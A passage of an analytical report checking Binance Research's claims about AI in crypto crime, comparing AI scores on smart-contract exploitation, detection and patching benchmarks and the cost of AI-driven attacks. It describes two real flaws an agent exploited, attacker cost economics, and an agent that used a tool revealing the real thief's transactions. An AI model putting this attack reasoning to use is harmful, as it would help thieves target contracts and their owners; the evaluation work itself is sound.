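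More criminals seem to be using AI. TRM Labs scored AI use in cryptocurrency crime at 54 out of 100 in 2026, up from about 28 in 2024 (Faridi, 2026, *AI Tools Increasingly Being Leveraged To Enable Crypto Crime*). The score measures how widely criminals have adopted AI, so it is weak evidence of how much more they earn with it.

### The rise in impersonation

Impersonation scammers pretend to be someone the victim trusts, such as a government agency or a company's support staff. Chainalysis reported that these scams grew by 1,400%, to fifteen times their earlier level. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* described this as growth in volume and gave a separate increase of over 600% for payments.

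The growth probably started from a low level. Burns Koven said fake high-yield investments and pig-butchering scams were still the largest categories by volume, but she gave no dollar amount for impersonation in either year.

Binance's report cites the 1,400% figure in a passage about AI-enabled scams, but impersonation doesn't require AI. Burns Koven's main example was a wave of text messages made to look like they came from E-ZPass, an American road toll system. The gang that sent them used Lighthouse, a phishing kit with hundreds of templates for fake websites. In 20 days, criminals used Lighthouse to create about 200,000 fake sites and attract more than a million potential victims. This kind of scam needs only a template and a mass-texting tool, although AI may help to write the messages.

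The toll scam also shows how loosely people use the term "crypto scam". Burns Koven said the gang paid for its software in cryptocurrency, but did not say that victims lost any. Yet Garcia (2026) opened *Mass texts and EZ-Pass phishing* with the toll messages and then wrote that "these scammers" were using cryptocurrency to steal $17 billion.

The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026) says that scammers' use of AI for impersonation led to the 1,400% surge and to $14 billion in losses. But the $14 billion covers every kind of cryptocurrency scam that Chainalysis found, including those with no known link to AI.

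### The age of the 88% figure

Binance Research wrote that cryptocurrency "now accounts for 88% of all detected deepfake fraud cases globally". The figure comes from Sumsub, which published it on 28 November 2023, almost two and a half years before Binance used it. Deepfake tools have improved greatly since then, and criminals may have shifted to other targets.

The figure is also much narrower than "globally" suggests. Sumsub counted deepfakes in its own customers' identity checks, and those customers included Binance, Bybit and another large exchange, Huobi, according to Sumsub's *APAC Deepfake Incidents Surge 1530% in the Past Year*. A bank that used a different provider would not appear in the data. If Sumsub performed most of its checks for exchanges, most of the deepfakes it found would come from exchanges even if criminals attacked every industry equally. Comparing deepfakes per thousand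 checks in each industry would be fairer.

These cases are also mostly attempts to get a false face past an identity check, often to open an account, rather than scams in which a deepfake deceives a victim. A scammer can use such an account to receive stolen money, but the 88% doesn't measure how many people lost money to deepfakes or how much they lost.

Infosecurity Magazine reported the figure correctly at the time, as a share of the cases "detected by Sumsub in 2023". By 2026, BeInCrypto was repeating Binance's version, which left out those limits, as a current worldwide figure. Binance could have looked for a newer figure, since Sumsub has published a report with data from 2024 and 2025.

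### Why $17 billion is an estimate

Chainalysis's scam total, like its other crime totals, grows as the firm identifies more wallets. By January 2026, the firm had found at least $14 billion in scam payments for 2025 and expected the total to exceed $17 billion. Binance Research correctly described the $17 billion as a projection, but several headlines presented it as money already known to be stolen.

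The projection is reasonable. Chainalysis first reported $9.9 billion for 2024 and later raised this to $12 billion, an increase of 21%, according to Investment Executive (2026). The same increase would raise $14 billion to about $17 billion. Revisions can be much larger. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* raised the total for all cryptocurrency crime in 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion, mostly because Chainalysis had identified more criminal organisations and their suppliers.

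The growth rate depends on which versions of the totals one compares. The first count for 2025 was 41% higher than the first count for 2024, but only 17% higher than the revised 2024 count. Binance gave a 30% increase, which matches comparing the $17 billion projection with the $13 billion that Infosecurity Magazine used for 2024. Comparing first counts is probably fairest, although some of that increase may come from Chainalysis finding scam wallets faster.

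AMBCrypto's *Crypto scam losses could reach $17B as approval phishing operations scale* reported that, as of June 2026, Chainalysis still put the total for 2025 at $14 billion or more, with a possible rise to $17 billion. It also reported that the average payment to a scam address had grown by 253% in a year. If that average covers the same scams as the total, the number of payments must have fallen by more than half, because the total grew far less. Such a fall would be hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is driving the growth by helping scammers reach more people.

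The FBI's total of $11.366 billion is surprisingly large compared with these estimates. It comes mostly from Americans, yet it equals 81% of the $14 billion that Chainalysis had found worldwide. Americans are unlikely to have suffered four fifths of the world's losses, so Chainalysis is probably still missing many scams, or the FBI is counting more kinds of loss.

The FBI's total for cryptocurrency losses includes any complaint that refers to cryptocurrency, so it covers extortion and ransomware as well as scams, and could include money that victims sent by bank transfer. Cryptocurrency investment fraud alone accounted for about $7.2 billion. The FBI removes duplicates where it can, but some losses may still appear twice, for instance when a victim reports a scam and later reports a fake recovery firm that promised to get the money back.

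On the other hand, the FBI knows only about victims who complain, and many never do. Chainalysis can see payments from victims who told nobody, but only if the money moved on a blockchain and went to a wallet the company has linked to a scam.

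## Is AI twice as good at attacking smart contracts as at defending them?

The evidence doesn't support a general two-to-one ratio. Binance's researchers took it from two scores of a single model on a test from February 2026, and the scores measure different tasks on different sets of flaws. Repeats of the test and newer tests mostly give ratios below two, and in some of them AI finds flaws that it can't exploit. Attackers had an advantage before AI and still do, because they need only one flaw while defenders have to deal with all of them.

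### Where the ratio comes from

Binance Research compared two of OpenAI's scores for GPT-5.3-Codex on EVMbench and ran no experiment of its own. The model scored 72.2% in "exploit" mode and half that, or about 36%, in "detect" mode. EVMbench, released on 18 February 2026, tests agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a code runner.

The original test contained 120 serious flaws from 40 audits, which are security reviews of a project's code. Most come from contests on Code4rena, a site where independent reviewers compete to find flaws for a reward. A few come from audits of Tempo, a blockchain for payments, according to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026).

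EVMbench has three modes. Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* lists the number of flaws and the best original score in each:

| Mode | The agent's task | How the test scores it | Flaws | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Write a report on the flaws in a project's code | An AI judge checks which of the known flaws are in the report | 120 | 45.6% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
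| Patch | Change the code to remove the flaws | The attack must fail and the project's own tests must still pass | 45 | 41.5% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| Exploit | Take the funds from contracts on a private test blockchain | A program replays the agent's transactions and checks the balances | 24 | 72.2% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |

A different model, Claude Opus 4.6 from the AI company Anthropic, has the best detection score. Attackers and defenders can each choose the model that is best at their task. Comparing the best exploitation score with the best detection score lowers the ratio from 2.0 to about 1.6.

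OpenAI has since revised its figures slightly. Its page now lists 117 flaws and an exploit score of 71.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex. The score for GPT-5, an older model, is now 33.3%, up from the 31.9% in The Paypers' *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench smart contract benchmark*. OpenAI doesn't explain the change, but removing one flaw from exploit mode would account for it. GPT-5.3-Codex would have gone from 17⅓ points out of 24 to 16⅓ out of 23, and GPT-5 would have kept its 7⅔ points, which matches the old and new percentages.

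The revision hardly affects the ratio, but each flaw in exploit mode accounts for about four percentage points, so a few lucky or unlucky results could change the ratio a lot. If the flaws were a random sample of all serious flaws, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would be roughly 1.4 to 2.8.

### Finding one flaw or finding them all

EVMbench's exploit mode doesn't normally tell the agent where the flaw is, so an agent that steals funds has nearly always found the flaw first. On the same flaws and with the same effort, an agent should therefore be at least as good at detection as at exploitation. GPT-5.3-Codex could score twice as high on exploitation only because the two modes use different flaws and reward different behaviour.

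Paradigm's *Introducing EVMbench* describes the 24 flaws selected for the exploit test as critical bugs that let an attacker drain funds. Many other serious flaws don't, for instance because they only lock up users' money. The selected flaws may be easier or harder to find than the rest, so a fair comparison would use detection scores for the same 24. Those scores should be easy to calculate because OpenAI has released the tasks and the grading software.

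The agent also gets much better feedback in exploit mode. It can see whether the funds have moved and try something else if they haven't. An auditor never gets a signal that the list of flaws is complete. OpenAI found that agents in detect mode sometimes stop after finding one issue.

Stopping early greatly lowers an agent's score in detect mode. The test has an average of three flaws per project, so an agent that found one in every project and then stopped would score 33%. An attacker using that agent would still have a possible way into all 40 projects.

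*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) shows the size of this effect. It reports a repeat of the test with more models, giving both the share of flaws that each agent found and the number of projects in which it found at least one. GPT-5.3-Codex on its medium setting found 21.7% of the flaws, but it found at least one in 20 of the 40 projects, or 50%. The second figure is 2.3 times the first, although the agent hadn't attacked anything. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 47.5% and 75%, a ratio of 1.6. Counting projects instead of flaws can therefore produce a ratio of about two on its own.

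The attacker's advantage can be much larger than two to one. Suppose a contract has three flaws and an agent has an independent 50% chance of finding each. It finds at least one, which is enough for an attack, 87.5% of the time, but finds all three, which a full defense requires, only 12.5% of the time. The same gap would exist between a human attacker and a human auditor with equal skills, so it isn't evidence that AI is better at attack.

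Detect mode measures only recall and ignores false positives, which makes its scores too generous and biases the ratio in the other direction. An agent could list a hundred suspected flaws for every real one without losing a point. OpenAI says it can't reliably tell whether an extra finding is a false alarm or a real flaw that the human auditors missed.

### When the agent already knows the flaw

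Defenders also have to repair what they find. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 41.5% in patch mode, so its exploit score was 1.7 times as high. This is close to Binance's ratio, but in both modes the agent first had to find the flaw.

EVMbench separated the two steps by giving another model, GPT-5.2, hints about which mechanism was broken. According to Peng and colleagues, its exploit score then rose from 62.5% to 76.4%, and further hints about the grading raised it to 95.8%. In patch mode, GPT-5.2 scored 90.2% with a hint about the broken mechanism. With similar help, the model was therefore somewhat better at repairing flaws than at exploiting them, although the two modes again used different flaws.

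The EVMbench paper concluded from these experiments that finding flaws was "the primary bottleneck". This difficulty holds back attackers as well as defenders. Binance's researchers used the same test to argue that AI currently favours attackers, but that conclusion needs a comparison that EVMbench wasn't designed to make.

### Errors in the test and answers in the training data

OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed part of EVMbench in March and concluded that at least four of the benchmark's high-severity flaws were invalid. Two of the supposed attacks relied on arithmetic errors that the contracts' programming language automatically blocks. Checks already in the contracts would stop the other two. An agent that correctly left these flaws out of its report would lose points.

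This matters for ranking agents with similar scores, but much less for the ratio. If GPT-5.3-Codex had missed all four, removing them would raise its detection score from about 36% to 37%, and the ratio would still be 1.9. All four were in Tempo's code, while most of the test comes from contests, so the error rate in the rest of the test may be lower.

OpenZeppelin was also worried about contamination, the presence of a test's answers in a model's training data. The vulnerabilities in EVMbench come mostly from audits that were public in 2024 and 2025. The test cuts off the agents' web access, but a model may already have been trained on the audit reports. According to OpenZeppelin, the training data of Claude Opus 4.6 ran to May 2025 and that of GPT-5.2 to August 2025.

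Peng and colleagues estimated that about 36 of the 40 projects predate August 2025. They acknowledged having no direct evidence that any model had memorised the answers. Memorisation could raise both scores, so its effect on the ratio isn't obvious. It probably helps detection more, because a model that recalls an audit report can name the flaw but must still write working code to exploit it.

### The same test with other models

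Between 28 February and 8 March 2026, Peng and colleagues ran 26 configurations in detect mode and 15 in exploit mode. A configuration is a model with a particular setting and scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools). The best exploitation score, 61.1% by Claude Sonnet 4.6, was 1.3 times the best detection score, 47.5% by Claude Opus 4.6.

In tests by Peng and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex's exploit score was between 41% and 50%, depending on how much reasoning they allowed, compared with 72.2% in OpenAI's own run. They ran most configurations only once and reached the models through an intermediary, OpenRouter, so their scores could be too low. But a result that falls by more than 20 points when someone else runs the same test is a weak basis for a general claim about AI.

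All 15 exploit configurations also took the detection test, so it is possible to calculate a ratio for each. These are some of them:

| Model | Detection | Exploitation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.7% | 45.8% | 2.75 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, medium reasoning | 21.7% | 49.7% | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.2% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, low reasoning | 27.5% | 41.7% | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.5% | 58.3% | 1.2 |
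| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.0% | 32.0% | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 25.8% | 16.7% | 0.6 |

The median of all 15 ratios is 1.2. Three are above two, and four are below one. The ratio fell from 2.75 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro to 0.9 for its update, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of this variation is luck, because the tests were single runs and included few exploit flaws, but the ratio does not look like a stable property of AI.

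Errors by the AI judge probably don't explain the result. Peng and colleagues gave it 120 slightly altered reports that still identified the right flaws, and it accepted them all. When they gave it 120 wrong reports, it accepted only three. Two newer judges each accepted one wrong report.

### Tests on contracts that thieves really attacked

EVMbench is easier than a real attack in some ways. Its contracts run on a clean private blockchain, without the other contracts and balances that would surround them in reality. OpenAI also notes that many widely used contracts receive much more scrutiny than those in the test.

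Peng and colleagues therefore collected 22 real thefts that took place after mid-February 2026, too recently for the models to have seen them in training. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, detected the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that the researchers could grade, or 65%. Five agents then each tried to exploit all 22, with six hours per case, and none of the 110 attempts made a profit.

The detection rate was higher here than on EVMbench, partly because each case had only one flaw, so an agent that stopped after finding it missed nothing. All or nearly all agents found the flaw in six cases, and no agent found it in four others. When trying to exploit a flaw, agents spent much of their time reading code without settling on a plan, or gave up after several failed transactions.

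On these cases, AI was much better at detecting vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, the reverse of Binance's claim. But 22 cases is a small sample. An agent that could exploit one in eight such contracts would still have about a 5% chance of failing at all 22.

In April, researchers at the venture capital firm a16z found a similar gap with an agent running GPT-5.4, according to MPost's *When AI Agent Finds The Bug But Can’t Break The System*. They tested it on 20 past thefts that involved price manipulation, and it exploited the flaw in ten. They then discovered that one of its tools showed later transactions, so it could look up what the real thief did. After they blocked access to those transactions, it exploited the flaw in only two cases. It still found the flaw in every case where it failed to exploit it.

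Written guidance raised the result to 70%. The researchers had based the guidance on the same 20 thefts, so the result is poor evidence of how the agent would do on new ones. The improvement does suggest that the model lacked know-how more than basic ability.

Anthropic's tests of AI's ability to attack are much more worrying. They use SCONE-bench, which measures only exploitation, again on copies of contracts that thieves had attacked. In the first version, from 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20 contracts that were robbed after its training data ended. Peng and colleagues tested its successor, Opus 4.6, and it exploited none, so progress in AI can't explain the difference.

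*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported in May that another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had exploited all 12 contracts in an updated version of the test. The thefts from those contracts came to light after 1 January 2026, when the training data of every model in the comparison had already ended.

The model had eight tries at each contract. An agent with a 25% chance of success on each independent try would succeed at least once in eight tries about 90% of the time. Allowing several tries is realistic for an attacker, who can repeat a cheap attempt and needs only one success. A defender can repeat an audit too, but each run may add false alarms that someone has to check.

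The tests also used different thefts and different software, and it isn't clear how much each difference affected the results. AI could clearly do better than Peng's result of zero by May, and probably could in March too, given the earlier result for Opus 4.5.

### CyberChainBench

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), published in June, is the broadest test of all three tasks and draws on 541 real thefts from 2020 to 2026. The agent gets the address of a contract on a copy of the blockchain as it was at the time, rather than a folder of code. For about a fifth of the contracts, the source code isn't public, so the agent has to work from a machine-readable version.

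GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model released in April, had the best overall scores, with 37.5% for detection, 43.7% for exploitation and 23.4% for patching. Its exploitation score was about 1.2 times its detection score. The same ratio was 1.25 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Even these ratios overstate the attackers' advantage, because the researchers told the agents in the exploit task what type of flaw the contract had and which function contained it. Agents in the detection task had to find both facts themselves and got no credit unless both were right. The researchers supplied the facts in order to measure how well agents write exploits separately from how well they find flaws, so the exploit score isn't the success rate of an attacker who starts from nothing.

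If finding the flaw and exploiting it were independent, GPT-5.5 would do both about 16% of the time (0.375 × 0.437). The true figure is probably higher, because contracts that are easy to analyse tend to be easy to attack, and an agent can sometimes exploit a flaw it has mislabelled.

Exploit agents could also test their attacks repeatedly within 30 minutes and keep the best result, while detection agents had no way to check their answers. But exploit agents were scored on the share of the real thief's profit they took, so an agent that stole half as much got only half the credit.

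Newer cases are less favourable to defenders. On thefts from before 2025, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 36.3% for detection and 44.9% for exploitation, a ratio of 1.2. On thefts from 2025 or later, which happened after every tested model's training data ended, it scored 20.9% and 38.8%, a ratio of 1.9. Huang and colleagues suspect that models had read about the older thefts, which would have helped detection more than exploitation. The newer result is the best support for a ratio like Binance's on contracts a model hasn't seen, but the hints given to the exploit agents are still a serious problem for the comparison.

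Defenders also have to keep the contract working, which attackers don't, and the patch scores show that this is difficult. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped the original attack in 98.9% of cases, but only 1.1% of its repairs also let legitimate transactions through, so it had mostly protected the contracts by breaking them.

Patching is also often impossible, because most smart contracts can't be changed once they are on a blockchain unless the developers built in a way to replace the code. Only 94 of the 541 cases were suitable for the patch task.

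### Agents built for auditing

The figures so far are mostly for general coding agents, which aren't necessarily the best tool for defence. Cecuro's *Specialized AI Detects 92% of Real-World DeFi Exploits Worth $97M* (2026), a February press release, compared a specialised auditing agent with a general one on 90 contracts that thieves had exploited since October 2024. The specialised agent detected the flaw in 92% of them and the general agent in 34%, although both used the same underlying model, GPT-5.1.

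If this is right, how a defender uses a model can matter more than which model it is. Security Boulevard's *Purpose-Built AI Security Agent Detected 92% of DeFi Contracts Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Cecuro's explanation that general agents tended to stop reviewing after flagging a few problems, even when they hadn't looked at much of the code. Reminders and to-do lists didn't solve this. In some runs, the agent used most of its budget on a minor contract and never reached the one with the flaw. OpenAI had noticed the same behavior in EVMbench.

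One reason to be cautious about the 92% is that Cecuro sells AI audits. It kept the specialised agent private to prevent criminals from using it, so outsiders can reproduce the 34% but not the 92%. The press release also doesn't report false positives, and an agent that flags nearly everything will have high recall.

The specialised agent's result is also less impressive in dollars than as a percentage of contracts. The 90 contracts lost $228 million in total, but the flaws it detected covered only $96.8 million, or 42%. If both sums measure the same thing, more than half of the losses came from the seven or so contracts it missed.

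An independent study found a smaller benefit from specialised knowledge. Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, collected 83 "skills", which are packages of written instructions that an agent can open when it needs them. They then ran newer models on EVMbench's detect mode, with and without the skills:

| Model | Flaws found without skills | Flaws found with skills | Precision with skills |
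|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 80.8% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.7% | 53.3% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 39.2% | 41.7% | 26.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.0% | 34.2% | 13.0% |

The skills helped GPT-5.5 a lot, and it was the only model that opened them in all 40 audits. Claude Opus 4.8 never opened one, so it probably found two more flaws mostly by chance. So even with good instructions, defenders have to make sure the model reads them.

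The study also measured precision, which the original EVMbench scores don't include. Without skills, GPT-5.5 reported 274 findings, of which 79 matched a known flaw, leaving about five unmatched findings per project. Some of these may be real flaws that the human auditors missed. Even if all of them were false, an expert who spent an hour on each would need about five hours per project, which is a modest amount of work for a contract that will hold millions of dollars. The work grows quickly as precision falls, and Claude Opus 4.8 produced four unmatched findings for every match.

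Recall may also overstate the agents' ability. Without skills, GPT-5.5 found 65.8% of the flaws, but those flaws had earned only 49.7% of the contest prize money. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 51.7% and 26.4%. Contests usually pay more for flaws that few people find, so the agents seem to have missed more of the flaws that people also struggle to find.

### What the newer scores imply

On EVMbench, GPT-5.5's exploit score can't be twice its detection score. It scored 65.8% on detection without the skills, and an exploit score can't exceed 100%, so the ratio is at most 1.5, or 1.2 with the skills. For Claude Opus 4.8 without the skills, the ratio is at most 1.9.

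GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April 2026, six days before the date of the data in Binance's report. The claim that AI is "currently" twice as good at exploitation was therefore probably already out of date for the best model on the test behind the claim. Binance's researchers couldn't have known this, because Gao and colleagues didn't publish their results until September. But Binance's researchers could have said which model the claim was based on and when it was tested.

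Contamination, meaning that GPT-5.5 saw the test material in training, might explain part of the improvement. OpenAI had published EVMbench two months before it released GPT-5.5, and the audit reports had been public for longer. GPT-5.5 scored 37.5% on CyberChainBench, which is a reason not to rely too much on the 65.8%, although CyberChainBench uses different contracts and stricter grading.

| Test and model | Date | Detection | Exploitation | Ratio |
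|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVMbench, GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | about 36% | 72.2% | 2.0 |
| EVMbench, best model in each mode | February 2026 | 45.6% | 72.2% | 1.6 |
| EVMbench repeated by Peng and colleagues, best in each mode | March 2026 | 47.5% | 61.1% | 1.3 |
| Recent thefts, best agent in each task (Peng and colleagues) | March 2026 | 65.0% | 0% | 0 |
| CyberChainBench, GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | 37.5% | 43.7%, with hints | 1.2 |
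| EVMbench, GPT-5.5 (Gao and colleagues) | September 2026 | 65.8% | not tested | at most 1.5 |
| The same with skills | September 2026 | 80.8% | not tested | at most 1.2 |

AI companies have since released stronger models. Anthropic reported in autumn 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in its report. The tests Anthropic named cover browsers and other ordinary software, so they don't give a new ratio of exploitation to detection for smart contracts. Both abilities have probably improved, but there is no strong reason to expect them to improve at the same rate.

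A high exploit score can also help defenders, because developers can run the same agent against their own contract before they launch it. A working attack is the most convincing kind of audit finding because it shows the flaw is real. If GPT-5.3-Codex really could exploit 72% of such flaws, a careful developer could use it to find and fix them first. After launch, attackers can run the agent too, and the developer may no longer be able to change the code.

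Defenders can also make contracts harder for AI to analyse, which none of the scores in the table measure. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, August 2026) tested this on 387 vulnerable contracts by spreading each contract's code across several blockchain addresses while keeping the source public. The share of cases in which AI agents identified the real cause of the flaw fell from 23.5% to 6.6%. The method leaves the flaws in place, and it also hinders independent researchers who scan contracts to warn their owners. A project's own auditors can avoid this problem because the developers can give them a map of the addresses.

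## What does it cost to attack a smart contract with AI?

In the experiment behind Binance Research's claim that AI-powered exploits "cost just US$1.22 per contract", running an AI agent cost $1,738 for every contract it exploited, about 1,400 times as much. The $1.22 is the average price of one scan, in which the agent searches one contract for a flaw and usually finds nothing.

### From one scan to one exploit

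The number comes from a December 2025 study by Xiao, Killian and colleagues. The study was a project of Anthropic and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. To test whether an agent could profit from contracts with no known flaws, they ran two agents in October 2025, one using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other GPT-5, against simulated copies of 2,849 contracts.

The contracts were all on BNB Smart Chain, a blockchain that Binance launched. The researchers narrowed them down in five steps:

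| Filter | Contracts left |
|---|---|
| Deployed between 1 April and 1 October 2025 | 9,437,874 |
| Follows ERC-20, the usual standard for tokens | 73,542 |
| Traded at least once in September | 39,000 |
| Has verified public source code | 23,500 |
| Has at least $1,000 available for trading | 2,849 |

Each agent went through the list once and found two new flaws, with exploits worth $3,694 in total. One flaw was in a function that was only supposed to estimate a user's rewards. The developers had left out the keyword that makes a function read-only, so every call credited the caller with extra tokens. The agent called it repeatedly and sold the tokens for about $2,500. The other flaw was in a contract that shared trading fees with a person chosen by each token's creator. If the creator chose nobody, anyone could claim those fees.

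The GPT-5 agent cost $3,476 to run, which gives these averages:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per contract scanned | $3,476 / 2,849 | $1.22 |
| Cost per vulnerable contract found | $3,476 / 2 | $1,738 |
| Revenue per exploit | $3,694 / 2 | $1,847 |
| Profit per exploit | $1,847 − $1,738 | $109 |

The agent spent $1.22 per contract scanned. An exploit would cost that little only if the agent could rob every contract it scanned. CryptoSlate's *AI agents spend just $1.22 to shatter smart contract security* wrongly presents the cost of a scan as the cost of an exploit.

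*An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (Hu, Chan and colleagues, 2026) also uses the figure, comparing its tool with a "Claude" agent that supposedly succeeds 51.1% of the time at a cost of $1.22. But the 51.1% is the combined result of ten models on a different set of contracts, and the $1.22 is what GPT-5 cost.

An attacker would have made a profit of $218 from the whole experiment. Xiao and colleagues based the calculation on GPT-5 because it was cheaper than Sonnet 4.5, whose cost they didn't give. With a model that cost 7% more than GPT-5, the attacker would have lost money on the same two vulnerabilities.

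The $3,476 covers only the fees for using the model. An attacker would also need to pay transaction fees and have someone build the software. But the researchers expect attackers to save money by skipping contracts that are unlikely to be exploitable, so they call their cost a rough upper bound.

### Why two finds are too few

The profit of $109 per exploit is close to meaningless because it is an average of only two exploits. If an attacker scanned many similar batches of contracts and found an average of two flaws per batch, about 14% of the batches would yield no flaws and 27% would yield only one. An attacker who found one flaw and earned the average revenue from it would lose about $1,600 on that batch.

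The true average could also be quite different from two finds per batch. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, so finding a vulnerable contract could cost from roughly $480 to $14,000.

The revenue is just as uncertain. The contract with the reward calculator held much more money in June, when the same exploit could have earned nearly $19,000. Finding it then would have raised the profit from $218 to more than $16,000.

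An attacker who scans a contract can't assume that the money will still be there when they try to take it, because other people may be looking at the same contract. Four days after the agent found the fee flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money from the other contract while the researchers were still arranging a rescue.

The result is also weak evidence about large DeFi projects. Most of the 2,849 contracts were probably small, new tokens, since a contract needed only $1,000 in available funds to qualify. An attacker could steal much more from a lending platform that holds $100 million, but such a platform has usually had much more scrutiny.

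### The $550 million and the $4.6 million

Xiao and colleagues also built the first version of SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Ten models each had eight tries at every contract. With up to 80 attempts per contract, the models together exploited 207 contracts (51%) at least once and took $550.1 million in simulated funds.

To limit contamination, the researchers separately examined 34 contracts that thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of them, for up to $4.6 million.

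Two of the 19 contracts accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million. The other 17 yielded about $370,000, or roughly $22,000 each. Opus 4.5 took $3.7 million in total, $3.5 million of it from a single contract, FPC. GPT-5 exploited the same contract but took only $1.12 million. Opus 4.5 got more because it attacked every pool of money that the flaw exposed.

A total like this depends heavily on whether the sample happens to include a contract holding a lot of money. The researchers found that the amount stolen depended on how much money the contract held at the time and had almost no relationship to the complexity of its code.

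This weakens their most dramatic trend, that simulated revenue doubled every 1.3 months in 2025. In the May 2026 update, Cheng and colleagues reported a doubling time of 0.7 months for models since Opus 4.5. Claude Mythos Preview took $35 million from 12 newer contracts, $15 million more than the next-best model. They attributed the gap largely to it being the only model to exploit all 12. One extra success on a contract holding a lot of money can therefore look like a huge jump in ability, though Mythos Preview was also clearly better.

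Neither the $4.6 million nor the $35 million can be used to estimate an attacker's profit, because the researchers selected contracts they knew to be vulnerable. A real attacker must also pay for scans that find nothing. The May update doesn't include a cost per contract.

### Does the cost fall by 22% every two months?

Binance Research said in its summary that the $1.22 cost of a scan was "falling another 22% every two months", but in the main text it called this a projection. "Projection" is the better word, because Xiao and colleagues had measured a past trend in something other than the cost of a scan.

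They counted how many tokens (the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for) four successive Claude models needed to produce a successful exploit. The median fell by 65.8% between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, in just under six months. That period covered three steps from one model to the next, averaging about two months each. The 22% seems to be 65.8% divided by three.

Three successive falls of 22% make a total fall of only 53%. A total fall of 65.8% requires each to be about 30%, so Binance's projection is slower than the trend it came from. After a year, a 22% fall every two months would reduce $1.22 to about $0.27, and a 30% fall would reduce it to about $0.14. If the cost instead kept falling by the same number of tokens each time, it would reach zero in about nine months. The results depend heavily on the assumed pattern, and three steps are too few to predict the future cost reliably.

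The trend also can't be applied directly to the $1.22, because it covers successful exploits by Claude models, while the $1.22 comes from GPT-5 and almost entirely from scans that found nothing. Models that exploit flaws more quickly won't necessarily stop sooner on contracts that have none. And using fewer tokens saves money only if the price per token doesn't rise.

### What newer models cost

CyberChainBench, the June 2026 test based on real thefts, shows that newer models can cost more. Huang and colleagues published the average cost per case for each task. The last column below is the cost of an exploit attempt divided by the model's exploit score, or roughly the cost of reproducing one full theft.

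| Model | Detection | Exploit | Patch | Exploit cost divided by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $0.29 | $0.34 | $0.50 | $1.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.97 | $3.27 | $5.13 | $7.55 |
| GPT-5.5 | $1.30 | $2.39 | $2.31 | $5.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.56 | $3.51 | $4.49 | $9.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $0.59 | $4.45 | $4.92 | $10.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $1.77 | $14.92 | $21.86 | $73.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.05 | $0.37 | $0.59 | $1.01 |

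An exploit attempt cost seven times as much with GPT-5.5 as with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5 was much more successful, but even after adjusting for that, it cost nearly three times as much, although it used about 30% fewer tokens relative to its score.

But attackers can use cheaper models than the newest ones from OpenAI or Anthropic. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, scored almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6 on exploitation at about a tenth of the cost. So the price of a given level of ability can fall very quickly even while the best models become more expensive. This is the strongest evidence for Binance's general point, though it doesn't support any particular rate.

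These costs aren't directly comparable with $1.22, because every contract was vulnerable and the exploit agents had hints about the flaw. The researchers also had special access to some models with the safety filters switched off, which a criminal can't count on.

Searching for flaws alone has become cheaper. In August, Huang and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology used AI models to scan 341 contracts known to be vulnerable. GPT-5.5 cost at least $42.64 in total, or about 13 cents per contract, compared with 34 cents for GLM 5.2 and 42 cents for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 fully identified the flaw in 96 contracts, at about 44 cents per correct answer. *Knowledge Over Parameters* (2026) reports a lower cost for a specialised detector, at most $23.70 for 359 contracts, or under seven cents each, after about $50 of training.

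An attacker could use the cheap kind of agent to choose contracts for the expensive one. Scanning the original 2,849 contracts at 13 cents each would cost about $360. If the scan flagged a tenth of them and GPT-5.5 spent $2.39 trying to exploit each one, the total would be about $1,040. If the scan caught both vulnerable contracts, the attacker would pay roughly $520 for each, less than a third of the original $1,738.

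Attackers would scan a contract that holds millions of dollars whether the scan cost $1.22 or $100. Cheaper scans mainly put small contracts at risk, because searching thousands of them becomes worthwhile when it costs only a few thousand dollars.

### What attackers and bounty hunters need to earn

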